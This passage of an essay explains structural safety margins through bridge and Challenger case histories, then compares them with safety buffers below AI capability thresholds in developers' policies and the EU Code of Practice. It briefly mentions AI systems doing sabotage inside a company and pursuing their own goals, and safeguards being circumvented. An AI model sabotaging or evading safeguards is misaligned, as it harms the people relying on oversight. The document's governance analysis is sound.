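If most failures come from mistakes, and the calculated probabilities leave mistakes out, buildings should fail more often than the calculations imply. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, Ren's 2024 dissertation, estimates that a building's annual probability of collapse is less than 1 in 100,000. The Eurocode's target for a member in an ordinary building corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million per year. If the true collapse rate were near Ren's upper limit, it would be about eight times the target.

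If this is the case and mistakes cause 60 to 90 per cent of collapses, sound buildings would collapse at a rate of 1 to 4 in a million per year. The target falls within this range, but the agreement means little because Ren's figure is only an upper bound and applies to whole buildings, whereas the target applies to one member reaching its limit. A building has many members and can often survive the loss of one.

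Unrecorded reserves of safety also lower the observed failure rate, whereas mistakes raise it. The researchers who set the American target for earthquakes, for example, suspected that real buildings were safer than the target implied. An observed rate close to the calculated one could therefore mean that mistakes are rare, or that they are common and unrecorded reserves absorb most of them.

Deaths are easier to count than collapses. According to Thoft-Christensen's figures, structural failures killed an average of 14 people a year in Britain in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction. That leaves about seven deaths a year in completed structures, in line with the rate that Calgaro and Gulvanessian cite. This is a very good record, but codes, checking, hidden safety and luck all contributed to it, and we can't tell from the number of deaths how much each contributed.

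### Mistakes that left no collapse

Collapses are a poor sample of mistakes, because a mistake that the margin absorbs usually leaves nothing to investigate. If 1 per cent of a million members in the model have only 60 per cent of their intended strength, about 400 of those 10,000 faulty members fail over 50 years, along with about 70 of the sound ones. An investigator who studied only the failures would correctly attribute 85 per cent of them to mistakes, but would not see that the margin had absorbed 96 per cent of the mistakes.

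Ren and colleagues quote an engineer named Allen, who wrote that safety factors help but are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". The claim is nearly true by definition, since every failure is a case in which the factor was not enough, so it does not show how many mistakes the factor made harmless.

Collapses also make mistakes look larger than they usually are. Suppose that equal numbers of members have 80, 60 and 30 per cent of their intended strength. The margin keeps about 70 per cent of them from failing, but 95 per cent of those that do fail come from the weakest group. Someone who studied only the collapses would conclude that nearly all mistakes were that severe, when only a third were.

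Investigators can partly correct for this by measuring how much strength the failed part had. In the model, for every member that fails with 60 per cent of its intended strength, about 24 others with the same fault are still standing. At 27 per cent, almost none are. A collapse caused by a moderate mistake is therefore stronger evidence of hidden faults in other buildings than one caused by a huge mistake, although the latter attracts more attention. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread of loads, and it would be badly wrong for a structure like Sleipner A.

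Direct evidence would have to come from structures that stood, and the little that exists was mostly found by accident. The Roeblings found the bad wire in the Brooklyn Bridge during construction, and investigators tested the metal of the Space Shuttle's booster rings because another part of the spacecraft had failed. The simulated beams of de Haan and colleagues are a rough substitute, because the simulation records every faulty design, including those that don't fail. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the faulty frame designs led to failure, though some of the errors added steel instead of removing it. For a proper count, engineers would have to recalculate a random sample of sound-looking buildings and open up their connections, which owners have little reason to pay for.

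The third-floor walkway of the Hyatt Regency is probably the clearest case. It hung from its own set of rods, and its connections had about 53 per cent of the strength the code required. It carried people for about a year and was still hanging after the other two walkways fell. In the model, about nine out of ten such walkways would stand for 50 years. The investigators tested its design only because the collapse of the other two had killed people.

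## What happens when optimisation trims the margin

The wide concrete beam that kept the far end of the Florida bridge from failing was a reserve of strength that nobody had counted. As their calculations become more accurate, engineers tend to remove such reserves because they look unnecessary. They may well be unnecessary for the loads in the calculation, but they can still keep a faulty structure standing.

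### A better wind model

Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, identify three sources of safety in a design, namely partial factors, characteristic values and hidden safety, which is the unwritten reserve that comes from cautious models. Calibration to older codes preserves this reserve as long as everyone keeps the same models, but it disappears when an engineer switches to a more accurate model. The switch also reduces uncertainty, which makes failures rarer, so the overall risk can rise or fall.

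They tested this on the Eurocode's wind model, which multiplies four quantities:

wind load = velocity pressure × exposure coefficient × force coefficient × structural factor.

Designers read the velocity pressure from a map of wind zones. The exposure coefficient adjusts it for terrain and height, and the force coefficient adjusts it for the building's shape. The structural factor accounts for the building's vibration and for gusts not hitting the whole surface at once.

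The estimates they adopted put the correct values at an average of 80 per cent of the Eurocode's for each of the first two quantities, 90 per cent for the third and 100 per cent for the fourth. Records from 265 German weather stations gave 82 per cent for the first. Multiplying the four adopted averages gives a correct wind load of about 58 per cent of the Eurocode's.

They then replaced the standard values with ones from on-site wind data and wind-tunnel tests, assuming that the new values are right on average and scatter less than the standard ones. The table gives the results for a range of materials and mixtures of load. The design value is the strength the calculation requires, as a share of the strength the Eurocode model requires.

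| Quantity replaced | Average design value | Change in average failure probability | Extra factor that restores reliability | Average design value with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity pressure | 80% | × 1.08 | 1.01 | 81% |
| Exposure coefficient | 84% | × 3.05 | 1.19 | 95% |
| Force coefficient | 92% | × 1.50 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Structural factor | 100% | × 0.80 | 0.97 | 97% |
| All four | 62% | × 4.22 | 1.20 | 70% |

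With all four replaced, the average failure probability rises from about 3 to about 13 in 100,000 a year. An extra factor of 1.20 on the wind load brings it back down, and the designs still need only 70 per cent of the original strength. They can be weaker on average and equally safe because the better model matches strength more closely to wind load.

The rows differ so much because some of the Eurocode's values are cautious and others are merely imprecise. The structural factor was right on average, so a better estimate only removed scatter and cut the risk by a fifth. The exposure coefficient was too high fairly consistently, and correcting it tripled the risk for a saving of 16 per cent. The velocity pressure was also too high on average but far too low in some places, and correcting the low values nearly made up for the strength removed elsewhere.

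Teichgräber and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the assumed accuracy of both models, which is hard to establish because nobody knows the true wind load. They had no data for the improved structural factor. They also leave out human error, as such studies usually do, so the factor of 1.20 restores reliability only for buildings without gross errors.

An invented example shows what this omission can hide. Two identical sheds, one on a hill and one in a valley, are designed from the same wind map. The map is right for the hill, but the real wind load in the valley is only 60 per cent of the mapped load. In the single-member model used earlier for mistakes, the hill shed has a β of 3.8 and the valley shed almost never fails, so their average failure probability over 50 years is about 4 in 100,000. On-site measurements let the designer make the valley shed weaker. This raises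 the average failure probability, and an extra factor of 1.04 on both sheds restores it. Together, the sheds then need 17 per cent less strength than in the original design.

The trimmed design is as safe as the old one if nobody makes a mistake. But suppose a mistake leaves one of the two sheds, equally likely to be either, with 60 per cent of its intended strength. That shed's chance of failing rises from 2.0 in 100 under the map to 2.7 in 100 after the measurements, because the valley shed can no longer absorb the mistake.

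Engineers also use up hidden safety without removing any steel. When an older structure no longer passes the standard check, because of a new code, heavier use or deterioration, they often reassess it with a more advanced model. If it passes, it stays in use, relying on a reserve of safety that the standard model did not show. *A study on the effects of hidden safety when assessing existing structures* (Teichgräber and Straub, 2022) examines this practice.

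### Why optimised structures tolerate less error

Optimisation goes further than a change of model, because a designer or program searches many designs for the lightest one that passes the check. The search tends to pick designs whose strength the model overestimates. Suppose ten designs all have a real strength of 100, and the model's estimates scatter randomly around it with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 115. With 1,000 designs, it will be about 132.

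If the designer then thins the chosen design until its calculated strength is exactly 100, its real strength will be about 87 in the first case and 76 in the second. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it occurs even if the model is right on average. Engineers who set a partial factor for model error by testing ordinary beams won't have allowed for it, because nobody chose those beams for their high calculated strength. Similarly, the wind study's assumption that wind-tunnel results are right on average is reasonable for a building whose shape is already fixed, but less so if the architect tested 100 shapes and chose the one with the lowest measured load.

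Optimisation also removes spare strength from the parts that were not critical. A column in a ten-storey building carries ten floors at the bottom and one at the top. Sizing each storey of the column for its own load takes 45 per cent less steel than using the same section all the way up. Suppose a mistake leaves the column in one storey, chosen at random, with 60 per cent of its strength. In the single-member model, that storey fails about 6 times in 1,000 if the column is uniform and about 40 times in 1,000 if it is optimised. Real designers usually change the section every few storeys, so the difference in practice is smaller.

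Spare strength also allows neighbouring parts to carry the load of one that breaks. If a piece of walkway hangs from four rods and one snaps, the load on each of the others rises by a third. Rods that were loaded to 60 per cent of their strength go to 80 per cent and hold, but rods that were loaded to 80 per cent go to 107 per cent and snap too.

Under compression, a stiffened plate, which is a thin steel skin with ribs welded to it, can buckle as a whole, like a column, or the skin can buckle between the ribs. To save weight, the designer thins whichever part would buckle later until both kinds of buckling would occur at the same load. But the two can then reinforce each other, and a plate that is not perfectly flat may collapse well below that load.

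The British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt described this behaviour in the early 1970s, for example in latticed columns that buckle as a whole at about the same load as their individual bars. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, repeat a warning about the "danger of naive optimization". They explain that optimisation often makes structures more sensitive to small imperfections from manufacturing errors, material defects and other causes, and that these imperfections can sharply reduce the buckling load.

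For many of these structures, theory predicts a buckling load of roughly

λ = λ<sub>c</sub>(1 − cε<sup>2/3</sup>),

where λ<sub>c</sub> is the buckling load of the perfect structure, ε is the size of the imperfection and c is a constant that depends on the structure. The exponent makes small imperfections surprisingly costly. If a bow of 1 millimetre takes away 20 per cent of the strength, a bow an eighth as large still takes away 5 per cent. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40 per cent of the load that a perfect dome would theoretically have carried. So in a structure of this kind, a deviation that code writers would regard as ordinary variation can do as much damage as a gross error elsewhere.

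Optimisation does not always make a structure more sensitive to imperfections. Ohsaki and Ikeda give the example of an optimised truss dome that is less sensitive to them than an unoptimised one, and they encourage designers to optimise against the worst imperfection. In *Optimum design and testing of a post-buckled stiffened panel*, Hunt himself, with Lillico, Butler and colleagues, optimised a panel while assuming that it was slightly bowed from the start. They also arranged for the skin to buckle first, so that the panel would still have strength in reserve. The danger therefore comes from leaving imperfections out of the optimisation, and the same probably applies to mistakes.

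### Bridges that followed a run of successes

A long record of success can trim a margin even without a computer. In 1977, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, they found a pattern among several famous bridges: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and the steel box-girder bridges that failed around 1970, including Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne.

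In each case, engineers had used a well-established type of design. Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had provided the strength accepted practice required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that had been secondary in the early, smaller bridges became decisive as the bridges grew. In the box girders, for example, slight distortions of the plates and stresses left by welding caused the steel to buckle, much as the theory of imperfections would predict.

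Sibly and Walker suggested that engineers had gradually forgotten the basis of their methods and the limits within which these were valid, which is easy to do after a run of successes. Before the Dee Bridge opened, the government's inspector had disliked its type of girder, but a historian quoted by Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004) says the inspector virtually admitted to approving it because so many apparently successful ones already existed. Even if all 60 or so had stood, a standard statistical test could not have ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 20.

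The bridges fit the pattern to different degrees. The Tay Bridge's spans were no longer than those engineers had already built, and its designer assumed a wind force that may have been barely a fifth of the real one, which looks more like an ordinary underestimate than a new type of behaviour. The intervals of about 30 years between failures are even weaker evidence. Sibly and Walker offered them only as a point for discussion, and Petroski's prediction of a failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, did not come true in that form. He instead counts two footbridges, in Paris and London, that the authorities had to close because they swayed so much under walking crowds. The mechanism is plausible even without the 30-year timetable, and it is easier to assess in single cases.

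### The Quebec Bridge

The engineers of the Quebec Bridge cut a written safety margin and also made a large mistake. The bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with a span of 1,800 feet, the longest of its type in the world. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had recommended lengthening the span from 1,600 feet to make the piers easier to build. He estimated the extra cost at $200,000, provided that he could make "desirable and justifiable" changes to the specification.

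According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, Cooper reduced the wind load from 56 to 30 pounds per square foot and raised the allowable stresses in the steel to 21,000 pounds per square inch under one train load and 24,000 under a heavier one. The 56-pound wind load had come into use after the Tay disaster. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* puts Cooper's stresses up to 9 per cent above what American rules allow today. The Canadian Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found them higher than any established by past practice, and noted that everyone involved had accepted them without protest.

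The mistake was an underestimate of the bridge's own weight. Designers have to guess the weight of a bridge before they can size its members, then recalculate it from the sizes and repeat until the two figures agree. Lockett (1987), in *The Lesson of the Quebec Bridge*, explains that the contractor's designers left out the recalculation. They had assumed that half the bridge would weigh about 31.4 million pounds, but it came to 40.5 million, 29 per cent more. Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, when part of the structure was already standing. He estimated that it would raise the stresses by 7 to 10 per cent and let the work continue.

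The older American rule gives steel a safety factor of 5/3, or about 1.67. Stresses 9 per cent higher reduce that to roughly 1.53, and a further 10 per cent from the weight error reduces it to about 1.39. A sound bridge should still have stood with that factor. The Royal Commission nevertheless judged the weight error alone serious enough to condemn the bridge, because stresses in the finished structure would have considerably exceeded even Cooper's generous limits.

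The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907, when the lower chords near one of the main piers buckled. These were compression members made of parallel steel plates, held together by light diagonal bars called latticing. *Quebec Bridge, part 2* (Griggs, 2016) gives a death toll of 75, with 11 survivors. The loads were no more than the builders should have expected at that stage, and the chords failed because their design was defective. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* identifies the latticing as the main cause.

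Peter Szlapka, who designed the chords, had made the latticing stronger than his formula required, by what he considered a liberal amount. This was the kind of reserve against ignorance that Hansson recommends, but it was too small. Even after the collapse, the commissioners could not say what the smallest safe latticing would have been. They concluded that engineers could build a safe bridge of that span, but only with considerably more metal than they would need if they understood steel columns better.

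The commissioners did not think the two engineers had been trying to save money, and Lockett thinks the higher stresses seemed reasonable at the time and became critical only in combination with the other errors. This makes Quebec a better argument against trimming than a case of recklessness would be, because Cooper had defensible reasons for cutting the margin but did not yet know that the bridge also contained two mistakes.

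### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, when a wind of 42 miles per hour made it oscillate until it twisted apart. The federal investigators, whose conclusions STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints, found that its designers had provided for all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind.

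Leon Moisseiff designed the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge with an extremely slender deck. It was only 8 feet deep, 1/350 of the main span, and its width was 1/72 of the span. Per foot of length, it weighed less than a fifth as much as the George Washington Bridge's deck. State engineer Clark Eldridge had earlier proposed a truss 25 feet deep, but the shallow solid girders were cheaper. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's transport department, reports that leading bridge engineers say Eldridge's version would still be standing.

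The sequence began when a band slipped on one of the main cables and the deck's up-and-down motion turned into twisting. The twisting changed the airflow around the deck, which pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. In this process, called flutter, each cycle took more energy from the wind than the structure could dissipate, so the motion grew.

In such a process, extra strength mostly delays failure. The deck twisted about 12 times a minute. If each cycle made the motion, say, 5 per cent larger, a deck that could survive twice as much twisting would last only another 14 cycles, or just over a minute. The real motion can't have grown that steadily, since the bridge lasted about an hour, but the remedy was still stiffness and a better shape rather than more strength. The 1950 replacement has trusses 33 feet deep and open grates in the roadway that let the wind through.

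The deep trusses on earlier bridges had provided hidden safety. John Roebling and his contemporaries had added them, with extra stays, partly because they knew that wind had destroyed several flexible bridges. The trusses worked so well that by the 1930s leading designers blamed those old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, and saw the trusses mainly as protection against sideways movement. Once designers had forgotten what the trusses were for, removing them seemed to save money without reducing safety. Calculating the remaining safety factor would not have revealed the danger, because designers did not calculate one for flutter.

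### A "safety factor of three"

A margin can also shrink when people reinterpret it, without anyone removing material. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings meant to seal these joints, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut as deep as its full radius, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three.

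The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He compared the joint to a bridge built to carry three times its load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the design has failed and "there was no safety factor at all". The shuttle's designers had not expected any erosion in the joint, so its presence showed that they did not understand what was happening there.

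Officials predicted O-ring erosion with a formula they had fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve. An error of that size alone could turn erosion of one third of the radius into two thirds, and any further effect that increased the erosion by half would then erode the rest. Several other quantities in the formula were equally uncertain, including the strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty.

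Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its safety standard for the Space Shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time, a safety factor of 2. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Officials defended this by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, because half of that was 1,900 seconds, well above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests produced cracks after as little as 1,150 seconds. Officials also argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

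Engineers can legitimately base a margin on partial damage, as aircraft engineers do when they design for assumed cracks. Feynman accepted that a slow-growing crack might leave enough time for a safe flight, but he noted that the FAA was considering giving credit for this only where engineers had tested the material thoroughly and analysed the crack with known models. The gap between observed damage and failure is a useful margin if people know how much the damage can vary. They did not know this for the O-ring erosion, and each safe flight made the erosion seem more normal.

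### The British reinforcement factor

The 1997 edition of the British concrete code, BS 8110, reduced the partial factor on reinforcing steel from 1.15 to 1.05. Engineers usually explain that British mills were supplying consistent bars that were well above the specified strength of 460 newtons per square millimetre, so the higher factor seemed to duplicate a reserve the bars already had. Designers could then use about 9 per cent less steel wherever strength determined the amount.

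The argument is sound as long as the bars stay that strong. If they only just met the specification, the cut would raise the failure probability in the single-member model from about 7 to about 30 in 100,000 over 50 years. For a member that a mistake has left with 60 per cent of its strength, the probability would rise from 4 to 8 per cent. The steel's strength above the specification had been available to cover mistakes, and code writers had now used it to reduce costs.

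A. N. Beal had warned in 1995 that reducing a safety factor is safe at first but dangerous beyond some point, and that nobody knows where that point is. Buildings seldom experience their full design load in their early years, so engineers might need many years to discover that they had passed that point, and by then thousands of buildings could exist with the lower factor. He also observed that the savings diminish as the factor falls, because minimum amounts of steel and limits on deflection increasingly determine the design.

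In *Structural safety uncertainties in codes of practice for reinforced concrete* (2004), Neocleous, Pilakoutas and Waldron simulated bending and shear failures in designs made to BS 8110 and the Eurocode. They suggested that raising the steel's characteristic strength might be more appropriate than using the reduced factor of 1.05. This is close to what happened. The next British steel standard set the characteristic strength at 500 MPa, according to The Concrete Centre's *Standards for reinforcement*, and the design factor went back to 1.15. Heaton Manufacturing's *Eurocode 2 vs BS 8110* gives the same 1.15 for current British use of the Eurocode.

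The stress that designers may assume in the steel hardly changed:

460 ÷ 1.05 = 438, and 500 ÷ 1.15 = 435.

The return to the old factor did not restore the old margin, because nearly all the saving in steel remained. Under the 1.05 rule, designers relied on the mills' habit of exceeding the specification. The later standard improved on this by requiring mills to guarantee the extra strength, so a batch that falls to 460 now counts as defective.

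### What trimming saves

The saving is considerable across a whole country's buildings. The construction industry is one of the largest users of materials and energy, and Teichgräber and colleagues see better models as a way to reduce its emissions without making buildings less safe. They caution that a 30 per cent cut in design values will save less than 30 per cent of the material. In a simple tension member, the steel needed falls in proportion to the load, but a beam's bending strength rises with the square of its depth, so a lower load allows only a slightly shallower beam. Other checks, such as limits on deflection, may rule out even that small reduction.

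Extra material can also do harm. On a long bridge, most of the steel may be there to carry the weight of the rest, as the designers of the Quebec Bridge discovered too late. A uniform reserve can be badly placed. If the wind map understates the wind in one area, the excess strength of buildings elsewhere does not protect people there.

Engineers can trim safety factors more safely if they spend part of the saving on tighter control of the work. Eurocode 2, the concrete standard, has an annex that allows lower factors on steel and concrete, for example 1.10 instead of 1.15 on reinforcing bars, if the builder keeps dimensions within tighter limits and has adequate quality control. The bars then have less reserve strength, but someone has to check where they are. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Reduced reinforcement through reduced material partial factors* recommends the annex as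 a way to reduce carbon and energy without any loss of performance.

At Quebec the safety margin and the control of errors both fell. Cooper never visited the site during construction. The owner's two full-time representatives on site were a recent graduate and a practical bridge builder without an engineering degree. The company's chief engineer had never worked on a span much longer than 300 feet, and he deferred to Cooper.

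## The case for a safety buffer below AI capability thresholds

When Theodore Cooper learned that the Quebec Bridge was heavier than its designers had assumed, he had to decide whether work should go on. AI developers face a similar decision whenever they finish training a model, and they too rely on estimates that may be wrong. Several of the largest developers base this decision on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards, such as tighter security or filters that block dangerous requests.

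Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Because testers can't let students try this, they give the model substitute tasks, such as questions about laboratory procedure, and infer from the results how much it could help a real attacker.

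That inference can go wrong, so testers can set a warning level well below the threshold. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. If the model stays below the warning level, the developer concludes that it is still some way from the threshold and continues. If the model reaches the warning level, the developer investigates more closely or installs the safeguards, even though the model may still be harmless.

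Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the capability threshold is 80 tasks solved, and the warning level is 50. A model solves 40, but the testers forgot to give it a search tool. If it would have solved 60 with the tool, the warning should have gone off, but the model is still 20 tasks short of the threshold. If it would have solved 85, the developer has released a dangerous model without knowing it. Like the safety factor in a steel member, the buffer protects against mistakes only up to a certain size, which here is 30 tasks.

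The buffer also has to cover changes after a test. Models improve before the next one, users find better ways of working with them, and safeguards take time to build. These use up the same margin as the testers' mistakes, much as a badly drilled hole and a violent dive both use up a wing's spare strength.

### Four proposals

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask for a large margin of safety when a developer argues that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to do serious harm in a particular setting. The argument from inability has several steps:

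1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe.
2. The team designs substitute tasks that the system would have to manage in order to carry out any of those plans.
3. The system fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
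5. The system will go on failing as developers modify it during its time in use.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers would be.

Clymer and colleagues expect problems with the last step, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. Attackers may also build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it, for instance, run code or retry a failed step. A developer can reply that such improvements will be small, or that it will watch for them and test again. Either reply works only if there is a margin between the system's test performance and a dangerous level of capability, because a system that only just failed could succeed with slightly better scaffolding.

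They also give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, with lower limits for worse outcomes. In structural terms that is a β of about 3.1, slightly below the Eurocode's target for buildings whose failure would have the least serious consequences. The figure is only an illustration, and the two probabilities cover different periods, but it shows how far AI safety cases are from the reliability that structural engineers aim for.

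Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) borrow the safety factor by name from engineering in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write standards for general-purpose AI. They write that formal safety engineering processes "always assume human fallibility", so no step in them can be certain. This is close to Hansson's reason for keeping a reserve. But Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately don't say whether or when to use each measure they describe, so a standards committee would still have to decide that.

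Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended in 2025 that developers set thresholds well below the level of a human expert, for instance at half that level. This lowers the threshold itself instead of adding a warning level beneath it. If experts solve 80 of the 100 tasks, the developer has to act at 40. The rule is easy to apply because it needs no forecast of how fast models will improve. But a model that gets half an expert's score on a test may not have half an expert's ability to do harm.

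In 2025, Google DeepMind expressed safety buffers in effective compute or in months. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. With a sixfold buffer, the company could multiply effective compute by six before the model reached the threshold.

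Measuring the buffer in effective compute lets a developer work out from its training plans when the buffer will run out. Months are easier to understand and can cover improvements made after training, but converting between the two depends on the pace of progress. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year. A sixfold buffer then lasts ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. If the pace doubles, so that two years' growth takes one, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same buffer lasts about five months. A buffer fixed in compute therefore gives people less time to respond when AI is improving faster.

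### The margin in the European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a safety margin from the companies that sign it, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The voluntary Code, released on 10 July 2025, is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

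For each serious risk, signatories normally define tiers, which are measurable levels of capability much like thresholds. They then compare the model with the tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable, and this is where the margin comes in. It has to suit the risk in question, and it has to allow for uncertainty in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example because a model becomes more capable after the assessment,
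- the assessment itself, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past,
- the safeguards, for example because someone gets round them or switches them off.

The Code lists faulty measurement among the things its margin is for, whereas the Eurocode's partial factors are not meant to cover gross errors. The Code's clause about past assessments also goes further than anything in those factors. A design office that has repeatedly underestimated loads still multiplies them by the same 1.35 as every other office. On a natural reading of the Code, a signatory whose earlier tests missed abilities that users later found should leave a larger margin next time.

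The Code does not set a unit or size for the margin. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the duty as one to "quantify the safety margin", taking into account earlier gaps in model evaluations and the possible failure of safeguards. If that reading is right, each company must choose its own number and justify it. A company could still comply with a very small margin if it could argue that the margin was appropriate, so the duty's effect depends heavily on how strictly the regulator assesses that argument.

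### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a safety buffer from the start. The framework defines "critical capability levels", its term for capability thresholds, and the company runs early-warning tests that should show when a model might reach one before the next round of testing. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision has no such figures, and the company wrote instead that it might test more often, or move the alert level, if the pace of progress made its safety buffer inadequate. The buffer is therefore meant to cover growth in capabilities between tests, and the company judges how large it needs to be.

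Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for help with cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that revisions might reach it within the next few months. It planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. This is how a buffer should work, because the warning came while the company still believed it had time to prepare. The case doesn't show whether the alert level was in the right place, since that depends on how accurately the company measured the distance to the critical level.

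The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Automated tests come with "indicator thresholds", results that suggest a model may have reached one of them and that prompt a more thorough assessment by experts. The indicators act as a warning level, but the framework specifies no distance between them and the capability thresholds, in compute, months or test scores, so an indicator placed right at a capability threshold would satisfy it.

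OpenAI has sometimes applied safeguards early. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a computer, as High in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Such precautions have much the same effect as a buffer, but people decide on them case by case, after they have seen the results and know the consequences of a delay.

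### How Anthropic's buffer lost its number

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had the most explicit buffer of any of these companies' policies. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a buffer of sixfold effective compute, larger than the interval between tests, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The buffer was meant to warn Anthropic before its models reached that level.

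Most of this sixfold buffer covered growth between tests, which left little for errors in the tests themselves. Suppose a model is just below the warning level, and call its effective compute 1. The next test happens when effective compute reaches 4, and the threshold is at 6. If that test sets off the alarm, the company can increase effective compute by half before the model crosses the threshold, which takes a little over two months at ninefold growth a year. But if the testers had underestimated the model, and it was really as capable as one with twice the effective compute, it would cross the threshold at 3, before the next test.

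In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict such a distance, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

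The same review disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, the prompting and tools that bring out a model's full ability. For example, testers had not always let the model reason step by step, or make several attempts and keep the best one. Both omissions make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought it had probably not missed much, but a buffer could absorb this kind of error.

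Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which came with the review, dropped the numerical buffer. It instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. It also lengthened the time allowed between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to hurry. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they let models improve for longer between tests, while the company no longer had to show any particular distance from the thresholds at the start.

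Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently, though this remained an aspiration. Structural engineers mostly did the opposite, limiting a beam's stress to 60 per cent of the yield stress without knowing how likely the beam was to fail. Toxicologists use a larger safety factor when they have fewer studies. Anthropic could reply that a specific figure would have suggested more precision than anyone had, and that following it might have diverted effort from better tests. That is a good argument against calling 6 a measurement, but a weaker one against keeping some minimum.

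The policy kept the vaguer requirement into 2025. Its May version let Anthropic deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Later that month, the company could not clearly show this for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. When testers must show that a model is far from a threshold and cannot, their uncertainty is enough to trigger the safeguards. This makes the reserve larger for poorly understood models, as Hansson would want.

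A similar difficulty arose with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold in that area, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to analyse the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did part of the required work without settling whether the model had reached the threshold.

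Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. The new version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, again has no numerical buffer, and the company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The wording of the thresholds still leaves some margin. One applies as soon as it is "plausible" that AI systems with wide access inside a company could carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. At that early stage, a developer can make a fairly simple argument for safety based on the systems' limited abilities. Anthropic also says it "may be sensible" to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds that would call for milder measures. These would serve as a warning level, but the company has not defined one.

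| Document | Is there a buffer? | Unit and size | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
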